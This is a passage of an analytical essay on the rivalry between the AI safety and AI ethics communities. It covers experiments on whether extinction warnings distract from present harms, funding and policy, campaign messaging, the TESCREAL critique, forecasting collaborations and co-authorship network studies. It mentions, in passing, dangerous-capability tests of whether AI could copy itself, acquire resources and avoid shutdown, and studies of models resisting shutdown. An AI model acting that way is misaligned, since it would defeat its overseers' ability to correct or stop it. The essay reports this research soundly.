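| **AI's capability to cause immediate risks** | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood of immediate risks** | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
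| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact of immediate risks** | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines made existential risks seem more plausible. Six of the seven figures for immediate risks are also positive, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant is an increase. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, most of these figures should be negative.

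The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone arguing that distraction occurs could fairly cite it. Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier results, found a small rise instead. Its estimate and uncorrected p-value imply a margin of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, while Study 2 asked them to rate only one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

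In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings show only that participants thought existential harms were less likely, and they don't seem to have thought those harms would matter less.

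This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction claim, in which a frightening story about the future makes people forget about the present. But participants read five short items and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks against each other and to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their test of the distraction claim relies on the three ratings. In the university's account, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

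Crawford and the critics who followed her were mostly worried about researchers, funders and officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and finds that the experiments do not settle who sets institutions' agendas, how institutions allocate funding and expertise, or what regulators notice. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

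Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis is about how warnings of extinction affect people's concern about present harms. Baum's advice also needs evidence about the reverse effect. A futurist who leads with biased software wants to know whether hearing about it makes people more worried about superintelligence, less worried, or neither.

### Grants, laws and news coverage

The spring of 2023 was a good time to look for displacement outside the laboratory, because the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement suddenly made existential risk prominent.

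The ethics side continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation, an important funder of such work, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $200,000 a year in 2019 and 2020, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021, and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI.

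Google searches provide similar but weaker evidence. After allowing for general interest in AI, weeks with unusually many searches about existential risk also tended to have more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches for "copyright" tended to be lower in those weeks, as did searches for "AI ethics", though only very slightly. The calculation omitted many other factors that might affect searches, and most people who look up copyright probably aren't thinking about AI.

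President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, was the first large American policy after the surge. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. That same month, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She still called the order "quite comprehensive".

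The British government's AI Safety Summit in November gives the distraction claim more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling bias, misinformation and automation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit still took up two days of ministers' time, the kind of attention that critics said was scarce.

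These figures can't show how ethics organisations would have fared without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made every AI subject more popular, so they might otherwise have grown even faster. Ford's decisions are also weak evidence about newer donors, who might have funded work on bias if they had never heard of superintelligence. At most, the record rules out the fear that concern about existential risk would quickly deprive ethics organisations of support.

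Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, once supported the distraction claim. After Hoes and Gilardi published their paper, he said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individuals' opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared distraction had not happened in either case. His main example was the executive order, which he thought had benefited both the safety and ethics coalitions despite their reluctance to work together.

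Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that regulators need to oversee AI's design, training, release and later adjustment, whichever harms they have in mind, and that many steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems. Each kind of risk therefore adds to the case for the same system of oversight. The scholars also warn that lawmakers are unlikely to act while the people asking for regulation can't agree on why AI is dangerous. If so, arguing over whether future risks distract from present harms may set presentists back more than the distraction itself.

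Evidence from the press also does not show existential risk displacing near-term concerns. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles about AI by whether they emphasised concrete near-term dangers, hypothetical or existential ones, or no risk. The emphasis moved towards near-term dangers from 2022 onwards, when existential risk was supposed to be crowding them out. Sweden's press is small, though, and coverage in English-language newspapers may have shifted differently.

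Lawmakers have also continued to address present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that California passed the first American state law on AI companion chatbots, and that Britain extended its Online Safety Act to cover AI chatbots after people used xAI's Grok to make intimate deepfakes. It also lists policy failures that would have disappointed both factions, including a stalled AI bill in Britain, a delayed and slimmer AI Act in Europe, and an American disclosure scheme that lobbying helped to shelve. In Britain, it reports, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. If that count is roughly right, presentists who want more time with ministers have much more to gain by taking it from the companies than from the futurists.

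Some policymakers have also accepted the distraction claim. A committee of the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and other immediate problems, although it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's view, objects that neither side's usual list of dangers fits the global South, where people in Kenya and other countries had suffered misinformation campaigns before chatbots existed. Attention to "present harms" can mean attention to the harms that rich countries notice, so focusing less on superintelligence would not by itself bring more attention to harms in countries such as Kenya.

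Some safety advocates think displacement has recently hurt their cause. They complain that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with the ethics community's concerns, which the Trump administration dislikes, and stopped listening before anyone could explain the danger of losing control of AI. This is an advocate's account of private conversations, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, the newspaper example leaves out this kind of harm, in which a cause loses support because people associate it with another cause, even when nobody's attention is limited.

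### Campaigning on jobs and children

By 2025 some people worried about catastrophic risks from AI had rediscovered Baum's advice and were testing it on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that years of warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise people and that campaigners should talk about employment and children. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote as campaigners, stating at the start that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". In a footnote addressed to fellow members of the AI safety community, they wrote, "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

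Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological explanations for the failure. People tend to defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by clinging more tightly to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers took these ideas from studies of other subjects and did not test in their survey whether any of them explains how people respond to AI.

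The survey, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, asked 1,063 Americans to compare eighteen messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw a given message about three times on average. The aim was to find out what would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

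Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent, with little difference between individual messages. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking doesn't split along the line between present and future harms. Inequality, one of Crawford's main concerns, ranked below weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophe that has not happened. Even the top-ranked theme is largely about the future, as Trippenbach and colleagues note that American unemployment was only 4.2 percent when they wrote. People seem to respond to dangers they can picture happening to their own families, and both factions warn of such dangers.

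The method also compares messages only with each other. One of the six themes had to come last even if all of them would have moved people to act, so the survey can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. It complements Hoes and Gilardi's experiments because it forced people to choose, whereas people who rate each risk separately can say they worry about all of them. People who have to choose tend to leave out extinction, which suggests that in a real contest for public attention, futurists are more likely to lose attention to presentists than the other way round.

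A British trial by the Social Change Lab had a broadly similar result for extinction, which came last, but not for jobs. Environmental harms scored 100 out of 100, jobs 58 and damage to relationships 38. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of their willingness to act was genuine. The best message evidently depends on the country or on how researchers ask the question.

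Trippenbach and colleagues also supported their case with online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and afterward, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a minor who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests a connection, but a few weeks of searches do not amount to a movement. Opinion polls are harder to use. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60 percent, whereas *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The poll questions presumably differed.

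The recommendations go well beyond these findings. The team advised campaigners to concentrate on jobs and children and to approach groups that were already likely to vote and protest. They expected this to make AI politically important and to create "policy demand" that would lead to measures against AI's risks, including the structural ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, repeats the conclusion that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The survey did not measure whether the strategy would make AI politically important or lead to such measures. The team's own focus groups suggest that even making AI politically important would be difficult, because people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw the threat as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

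Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has since moved AI sharply up the list of American voters' concerns, which also complicates the diagnosis. A warning of mortal danger can apparently reach the public when it comes from an insider who has quit over it.

The campaign also raises a stronger version of the recruiting objection. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a case like Raine's makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. Yet they recommend using such stories to make AI a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". A presentist who has spent years measuring which harms are frequent and severe has reason to object, even if the campaign helps pass a law that protects children.

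*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the best example of how such a law might eventually serve futurists. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Public attention moved from bad posts to the platform's design. The resulting Online Safety Act gave a regulator powers that ministers have kept extending, most recently to chatbots. This fits Baum's hope that institutions last, but every extension so far has covered another harm to people who use online services.

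Campaigners could test fairly cheaply the crucial step, whether concern about AI's effects on jobs or children makes people more willing to restrict superintelligence. They could show some people messages about these effects, show others nothing, and then ask both groups whether governments should restrict the development of superintelligence. If the first group supported restrictions no more than the second, a futurist would have no reason to expect public concern about jobs to spread in the way Baum hoped.

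## Mutual respect, and the case for refusing it

People will probably not work hard for a campaign if they suspect it is using them as recruits, or if their colleagues call their subject science fiction. All of Baum's strategies therefore need some mutual respect, which he mostly assumed. He knew that the debate was "sometimes bitter" and that presentists could resent the mere mention of long-term AI. But he saw the bitterness as wasted energy and advised both groups to stop "bickering" over which effects of AI matter most, without explaining how.

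### What respect asks for

A futurist who respects Crawford can state her argument in words she would accept. He doesn't attribute it to envy of other people's grants, and he admits that the defendants she writes about are suffering real harm. Crawford would owe him the same respect. She need not think machines are likely to escape human control, but she would have to admit that this would be a serious problem and that he may be worried for the reasons he gives.

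Baum did some of this himself when he set out each faction's reasoning, but he didn't ask the factions to do the same for each other.

Bristow and colleagues suggested some practical habits, beginning with vocabulary. Calling bias a "near-term" problem can imply that the people working on it are short-sighted, while people who call their own work "long-term" flatter themselves. If "safety" refers only to preventing human extinction, then discrimination by police software doesn't count as a safety issue, even for the people it affects.

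They also asked people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. An ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about recent AI is justified, and a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss every harm short of extinction. In a hostile group, people with doubts often keep quiet because each thinks nobody else has any, and one person who speaks up can correct that mistake.

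Some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real, for example by making their products sound powerful. This would be a small concession for a futurist, since it does not require changing a forecast.

*Measuring the Machine* asks for another kind of respect, for each field's expertise. Engineers should recognise the rigour of the humanities, and philosophers the practical constraints of technical work. But the thesis also cites Dignum and colleagues, who complain that in much "bridge-building" between disciplines, engineers build a system and ethicists criticise it afterwards. Everyone can be courteous under that arrangement while the engineers still make all the decisions. Dignum and colleagues wanted the disciplines to challenge each other's assumptions, which is harder than being polite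 and probably more useful.

### The hostility of 2022

In a 2022 report for Vox, Kelsey Piper described how little mutual respect there was between the two factions. She answered "Hahaha, no" to her own question of whether AI ethics researchers got along with researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people actually want.

Ethics researchers accused the alignment camp of neglecting harms that people were already suffering and obsessing over problems that might never arise. Alignment researchers often did not know what the ethics researchers were working on, and many regarded ethics work at the big labs as glorified public relations that saved companies from embarrassment without changing the course of AI development.

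Each accusation had some support from the accused. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that some people who work on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. Meredith Whittaker, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, joked in 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from public relations, the lawyers and the company's partners in the Department of Defense before she could tell it. Many ethics researchers also said that they wanted to do more but that their employers did not treat their work as a technical priority.

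Alignment researchers also accused each other of doing public relations. The most pessimistic thought that nearly all work on ethics, safety and alignment amounted to building more powerful AI with better publicity. So the complaint was really about working for AI companies, and people in either camp could make it or face it.

Piper thought the two groups fought because the public barely understood what either did, so each saw the other's projects as taking attention from its own. She pointed out that climate scientists who study today's heat waves do not usually condemn colleagues who study the worst case for the next century, and thought a healthier AI field could be like that.

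Her explanation probably accounts for some of the hostility, but it fits badly with what happened after the release of ChatGPT, when AI had more public attention than ever and the quarrel got worse. Bristow and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that the tensions had become more conspicuous over the previous eighteen months. More attention can, however, give people more to fight over. The comparison with climate science also overlooks that climate scientists broadly agree on how emissions warm the planet, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their worst case can happen at all.

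Bristow and colleagues thought that one of the root differences was arguably over whether people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The alignment community generally expects that they will, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. They added that the disagreement affects how much good faith others assume in people who warn about uncontrollable AI.

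Someone who thinks a danger is practically impossible has to explain why intelligent people keep warning about it, and money and vanity are obvious candidates. Someone who thinks the danger is clear has to explain why others dismiss it, and may suspect the same motives. Telling both to stop imputing motives leaves each without an explanation, unless they come to understand how a sincere person could hold the other view.

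By 2024 ethics researchers had called the alignment camp's concerns a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". People in the alignment camp had described ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status, and some had gloated over the press coverage their own ideas received. Bristow and colleagues found the subject so sensitive that they withheld several of their references, partly to protect individuals, and did not name those who commented on their draft.

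### The refusal of Gebru and Torres

Some critics think mutual respect would be a mistake. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She and Émile Torres developed the argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

They used the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained the less familiar ones in a 2023 conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance humans. The extropians of the early 1990s were the first to organise around this aim. Singularitarians expect machines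 to improve themselves until they far surpass people. Modern cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe, and rationalists try to make their own thinking as rational as possible.

The case against these movements begins with their history. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to control who had children to make some traits more common and others rarer. Torres said some went further and asked why people should stop at perfecting humanity when they could replace it with something superior. This idea became transhumanism, which later turned to genetic engineering and AI as better tools than selective breeding. Gebru said she had expected a subtle link between eugenics and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and was surprised to find a direct one.

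In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that profit explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, Torres said, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of these movements, whose members believed that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. On this account, the people who warn about AI and the people who want to speed it up belong to the same group of movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, quotes Torres's judgement that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

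Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. Engineers can use standard methods to test the safety of a system with a specific application, they argued, but not the safety of an undefined system such as AGI, so the promise of a "safe AGI" has no clear meaning. Gebru's institute adds that people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

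If all this is right, an ethics researcher who joins a safety researcher on a panel helps make a harmful project respectable. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal's special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that critics should not have to offer a rival utopia: "We don't want to debate on those terms." She preferred to apply AI to specific problems, such as diagnosing a disease, where people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling it.

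Gebru also had a practical reason for refusing. She told Truthdig that she first encountered these ideas more than ten years earlier, when their supporters were on the fringe of AI research and she could avoid them. They later came to direct much of the funding, and she named Anthropic as a company that had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. She felt they were preventing her from doing her job, which TIME describes as partly investigating the industry's reliance on poorly paid and insecure workers, many of them in the global South.

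The editors had a further reason to distrust appeals for civility. According to Metcalf, many of the papers in the special issue had struggled to find a publisher because earlier reviewers thought they sounded too negative about the AI community or generalised too much about people. He saw this as pressure not to say who holds power. A rule requiring respect could easily create the same pressure. But the contributors helped review each other's papers, and people who share a thesis are less likely to notice when it generalises too much.

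### Replies to the refusal

The main complaint about the TESCREAL label is that it conflates distinct ideas. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes it as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers inside and outside the alignment camp make the same objection to the critics.

Bristow and colleagues' reply concedes more and is harder to dismiss. They accept that a field can have objectionable origins, but argue that it can still develop in valuable directions. They also note that the critics admit they are unsure how many AI developers and researchers hold these beliefs. They therefore want people to separate the general aim of making AI safe from a particular doctrine about AGI's place in human history. A researcher who tests whether a model resists being shut down may have no wish to live forever or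 colonise space, and the accuracy of her results doesn't depend on what transhumanists believed in 1990.

They also asked critics to acknowledge good faith where it exists and to offer "viable paths to redemption". Torres's own history supports that request. Torres spent about ten years in the longtermist movement and worked on AI safety before turning to AI ethics, so longtermists can evidently change their minds.

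This reply works well against the argument from history but less well against the argument from money, because separating an aim from a doctrine does not make Anthropic's staff independent of Anthropic. A researcher might decline to share a platform with an AI company's safety team because the company would use her presence in its publicity. That is a reasonable judgement about the company. Respect only requires her to support it with evidence about funding and conduct, and not to assume the same of a university safety researcher who wants the company closed.

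The engineering argument doesn't depend on the argument about eugenics, and many futurists would welcome its conclusion. People who want governments to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe also think that nobody should build untestable systems. By refusing to deal with them, Gebru and Torres may lose allies for their own policy. The refusal is also not total in practice, since Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors rejected the pause letter but endorsed its call for watermarks.

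### Why some safety researchers keep apart

Some people in the safety community wanted an alliance and felt rebuffed. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post from the effective altruism movement, argued that ethics researchers should at times be "natural allies". It said Gebru and Margaret Mitchell should receive as much support as possible and called their dismissal from Google unfair. It then quoted a tweet in which Gebru rejected longtermism and effective altruism with an obscenity. People who have read claims that their life's work descends from eugenics may reasonably decide not to spend time seeking an alliance.

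Others think cooperation would be a poor use of effort even if everyone were friendly. Bristow and colleagues summarise this view as rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. If an uncontrollable system may be only years away, making today's software fairer will not matter for long. The comparison is persuasive only to people who already believe AI is heading for disaster. Even for them, it is an argument against working *solely* on present harms, which cooperation doesn't require.

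The fear of dilution is more serious. Suppose a company makes one team of twenty people responsible for every kind of harm from AI. A manager can see within months whether a chatbot has stopped insulting customers, but nobody can show her that a future system will stay under control. Staff who want to keep their jobs will therefore tend to work on the chatbot. After a few years the company still has a safety team, but hardly anyone on it studies catastrophic risks. Some safety advocates think something similar happened to the word "safety" in Washington.

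An ethics researcher has reason to fear the same team. Its manager would probably rather fix rude chatbots than ask whether the company should sell software to the police, so the dilution would hurt the hardest work on both sides.

Bristow and colleagues' answer was to build institutions in which separate teams or departments handle separate concerns. A government could have one office enforce discrimination law and another examine the most capable models, and judge each office by its own results. That would protect specialised work better than a single broad team would, though somebody would still have to set the two budgets. Piper's answer was that some research serves both concerns. If researchers learn how a model works internally, they can better tell when it is discriminating against people and when it is misleading them.

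### Structured disagreements

Bristow and colleagues also recommended "adversarial collaborations", in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute made the best-known attempt at this on AI risk and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "concerned" group were all experts in relevant fields, and their median forecast was 20 percent. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and their median was 0.12 percent. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for the end of the century.

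Neither group moved substantially towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close roughly 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. One question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

An invented example shows why even a good crux may not bring people together. Suppose one sceptic and one concerned participant forecast the risk of catastrophe as follows:

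| | Before the test | If testers find the ability | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptic** | 0.12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| **Concerned participant** | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| **Gap between them** | About 20 points | 24 points | About 15 points |

The forecasts are consistent if the sceptic gives the discovery a 10 percent chance and the concerned participant gives it 50 percent. Both would respond sensibly to the evidence. But if the discovery is made, both forecasts rise and the gap between them widens in percentage points, even though the sceptic has become about eight times as worried.

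The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that carelessness or misunderstanding kept the disagreement going. People can apparently understand an opponent's argument and still reject it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes respectful conversation will produce agreement. The study had only 22 participants, though, and people who volunteer for such a project are probably more patient than most.

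The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years. Such effects could mean extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median estimate was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent in the concerned group. Most of the sceptics therefore did not regard the subject as foolish. They expected serious trouble to take longer or to fall short of extinction.

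A second attempt came in November 2025 with *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers from both projects listed what they already agreed on, without trying to change anyone's forecast. Earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superhuman. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its effects to take decades.

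Much of their agreement was conditional. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody develops strong AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Each side could accept both statements without changing its mind about when strong AGI will arrive. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should accept more transparency and auditing, and that governments need more expertise. They thought that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

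This is a substantial list for people whose best-known work takes opposing positions, and several items resemble Baum's policy proposals. But the agreement existed before anyone wrote it down, so the list isn't evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind. It could still correct each side's readers, who may have assumed that the two sides disagreed about everything.

Both exercises paired people who worry about catastrophe with people who doubt it, which is not quite the split between futurists and presentists. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.12 percent may have no interest in biased sentencing software. Narayanan is closer to a presentist, since he has co-written a textbook on fairness in machine learning, but the joint statement's main points do not cover discrimination or the treatment of data workers. One of those points is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally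 good, which many ethics researchers would not endorse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's format also favoured futurists, because it required participants to express their views as probabilities of catastrophe, a way of thinking that comes naturally to many of them. For Burrell, accepting that format would mean debating on the futurists' terms.

### AlgorithmWatch's conditions

AlgorithmWatch has taken a position between refusal and unconditional respect. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the organisation accepts longtermism's basic moral claim, that people in the future matter, but rejects the method of calculation that usually comes with it.

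The method multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If ten thousand trillion people could live in the future, a project that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. By this calculation, no hospital or anti-discrimination law could do as much good.

Loi and colleagues concluded that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as such frameworks dominate, because one of them "is designed to override the other". They thought the two kinds of work could otherwise inform each other. They also thought the method had money and influence behind it. They cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed to alignment research. They also cited a fellowship it ran that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US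 Senate's work on AI policy.

They would still borrow quantitative and forecasting methods, provided that justice and autonomy were not neglected. In their own assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights, for instance, they compare risks systematically but state the limits of doing so and take evidence from many kinds of people. They also described a path to catastrophe that longtermists may be overlooking. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, a weakened democracy might fail to coordinate, and without coordination a society might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They suspected that longtermists neglect this path because it is hard to model, but admitted that empirical research was needed to test this.

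Some of their criticism is unfair. They wrote that longtermists conveniently focus on risks that do not threaten companies' business models, but the 2023 pause letter asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems, which would have cost them a lot. They also made dialogue depend on futurists giving up a method that many safety researchers don't need. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years can leave future generations out of the calculation, since that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

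Leaving future generations out would still change the argument. If only living people count, a one-in-a-million risk of everyone dying comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which present harms can easily outweigh. The two sides would then have to argue about how likely the catastrophe is, as the forecasters did in 2023. Even the sceptics' 0.12 percent would come to almost ten million deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone alive. Loi and colleagues would object that this figure treats a personal guess as a measured frequency, and that no total, however large, justifies violating a right.

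## Whether the two research communities came together

Two teams have used research papers to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. Papers show whom researchers worked with and whose ideas they discussed. They also cover the majority of researchers, who don't argue in essays, interviews and open letters as Gebru, Torres and their opponents did.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, mostly on machine learning and language processing, and kept those that contained any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This search returned many unrelated papers, so they had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

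They counted a paper with only safety terms as a safety paper, one with only ethics terms as an ethics paper, and one with both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two fields. The labels are crude because "explainability" was on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, although researchers in both fields use both words.

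The main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1 percent. Of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 crossed between the fields. If these people had chosen co-authors at random, about half the links would have crossed.

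Researchers therefore do prefer to collaborate within their own field, but Roytburg and Miller overstate this preference when they write that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. They measured links only among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, and counted 51 percent of them as mixed. Yet their percentages are consistent only if both people in every link are labelled either "safety" or "ethics", so they must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

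The second explanation is more likely. Co-authors share their paper's terms, so someone whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written one with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms. Under these strict labels, the 17 crossing links could not exist. Many of the "safety" and "ethics" researchers in the network have therefore probably published some work in the other field's vocabulary.

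Half of the field's regular authors have used both vocabularies, so it is misleading to describe them as two separate communities. Using both doesn't mean that every one of these authors was trying to bring the communities together. The more papers people write, the more likely they are to use a term from the other list at least once, and only about 9 percent of authors with a single paper had used both.

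Roytburg and Miller also measured how easily one researcher could reach another through a chain of co-authors. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. The table shows the share of pairs that a chain of a given length connects.

| Steps, at most | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
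| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To find out what chance alone would produce, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the field labels among the researchers. With random labels, a chain of five steps would connect 21.5 percent of pairs of researchers from different fields. The real figure was 16.9 percent, so something other than chance keeps the fields apart.

But two ethics researchers were even less likely to have such a connection. The ethics network is looser than the safety network, with long distances between its members. At seven steps, the difference between the cross-field figure and the average within the fields could be due to chance.

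### Whether a few people hold the fields together

According to Roytburg and Miller, contact between the fields depends on a few researchers who link them, and losing those researchers would do great damage. They traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and found that 88.1 percent ran through the 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors.

The figure was almost as high in the shuffled network, at 86.4 percent, so it doesn't show that the connection between the two communities is unusually fragile. If someone divided the same researchers into two groups at random, the same prolific people would connect the groups almost as often, because they have many co-authors and so lie on the shortest route between nearly everyone. The remaining difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but very small.

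In a second comparison, Roytburg and Miller rearranged the links but kept the number each author had, and the figure fell to 77.0 percent. The real network therefore depends on its hubs more than a random one would. But this mostly reflects how AI researchers collaborate, and is weak evidence about the division between safety and ethics.

The paper's experiment with removing the best-connected authors has the same weakness. After 100 were removed, the share of connecting chains that ran through the top 1 percent fell to zero, which the paper called "extreme fragility", but it also fell to zero in both comparison networks. Homophily did rise, from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, after 400 people were removed, but they made up almost a tenth of the network and included its busiest members.

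The study supports only the modest conclusion that researchers mostly write with people from their own field, and that crossing over is somewhat harder than chance would make it. Counting co-authorship misses researchers who read the other field's work and use its methods without writing a paper with anyone in it. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which is how safety researchers publish much of their newest work.

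### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and examined what the papers discuss. They released their study in March 2026, and a later revision covers 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from AIES and FAccT, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers.

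They distinguished four modes, or ways in which people in one field can treat the other:

- **Radical confrontation** is an active attempt to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement** is a refusal to deal with the substance of the disagreement.
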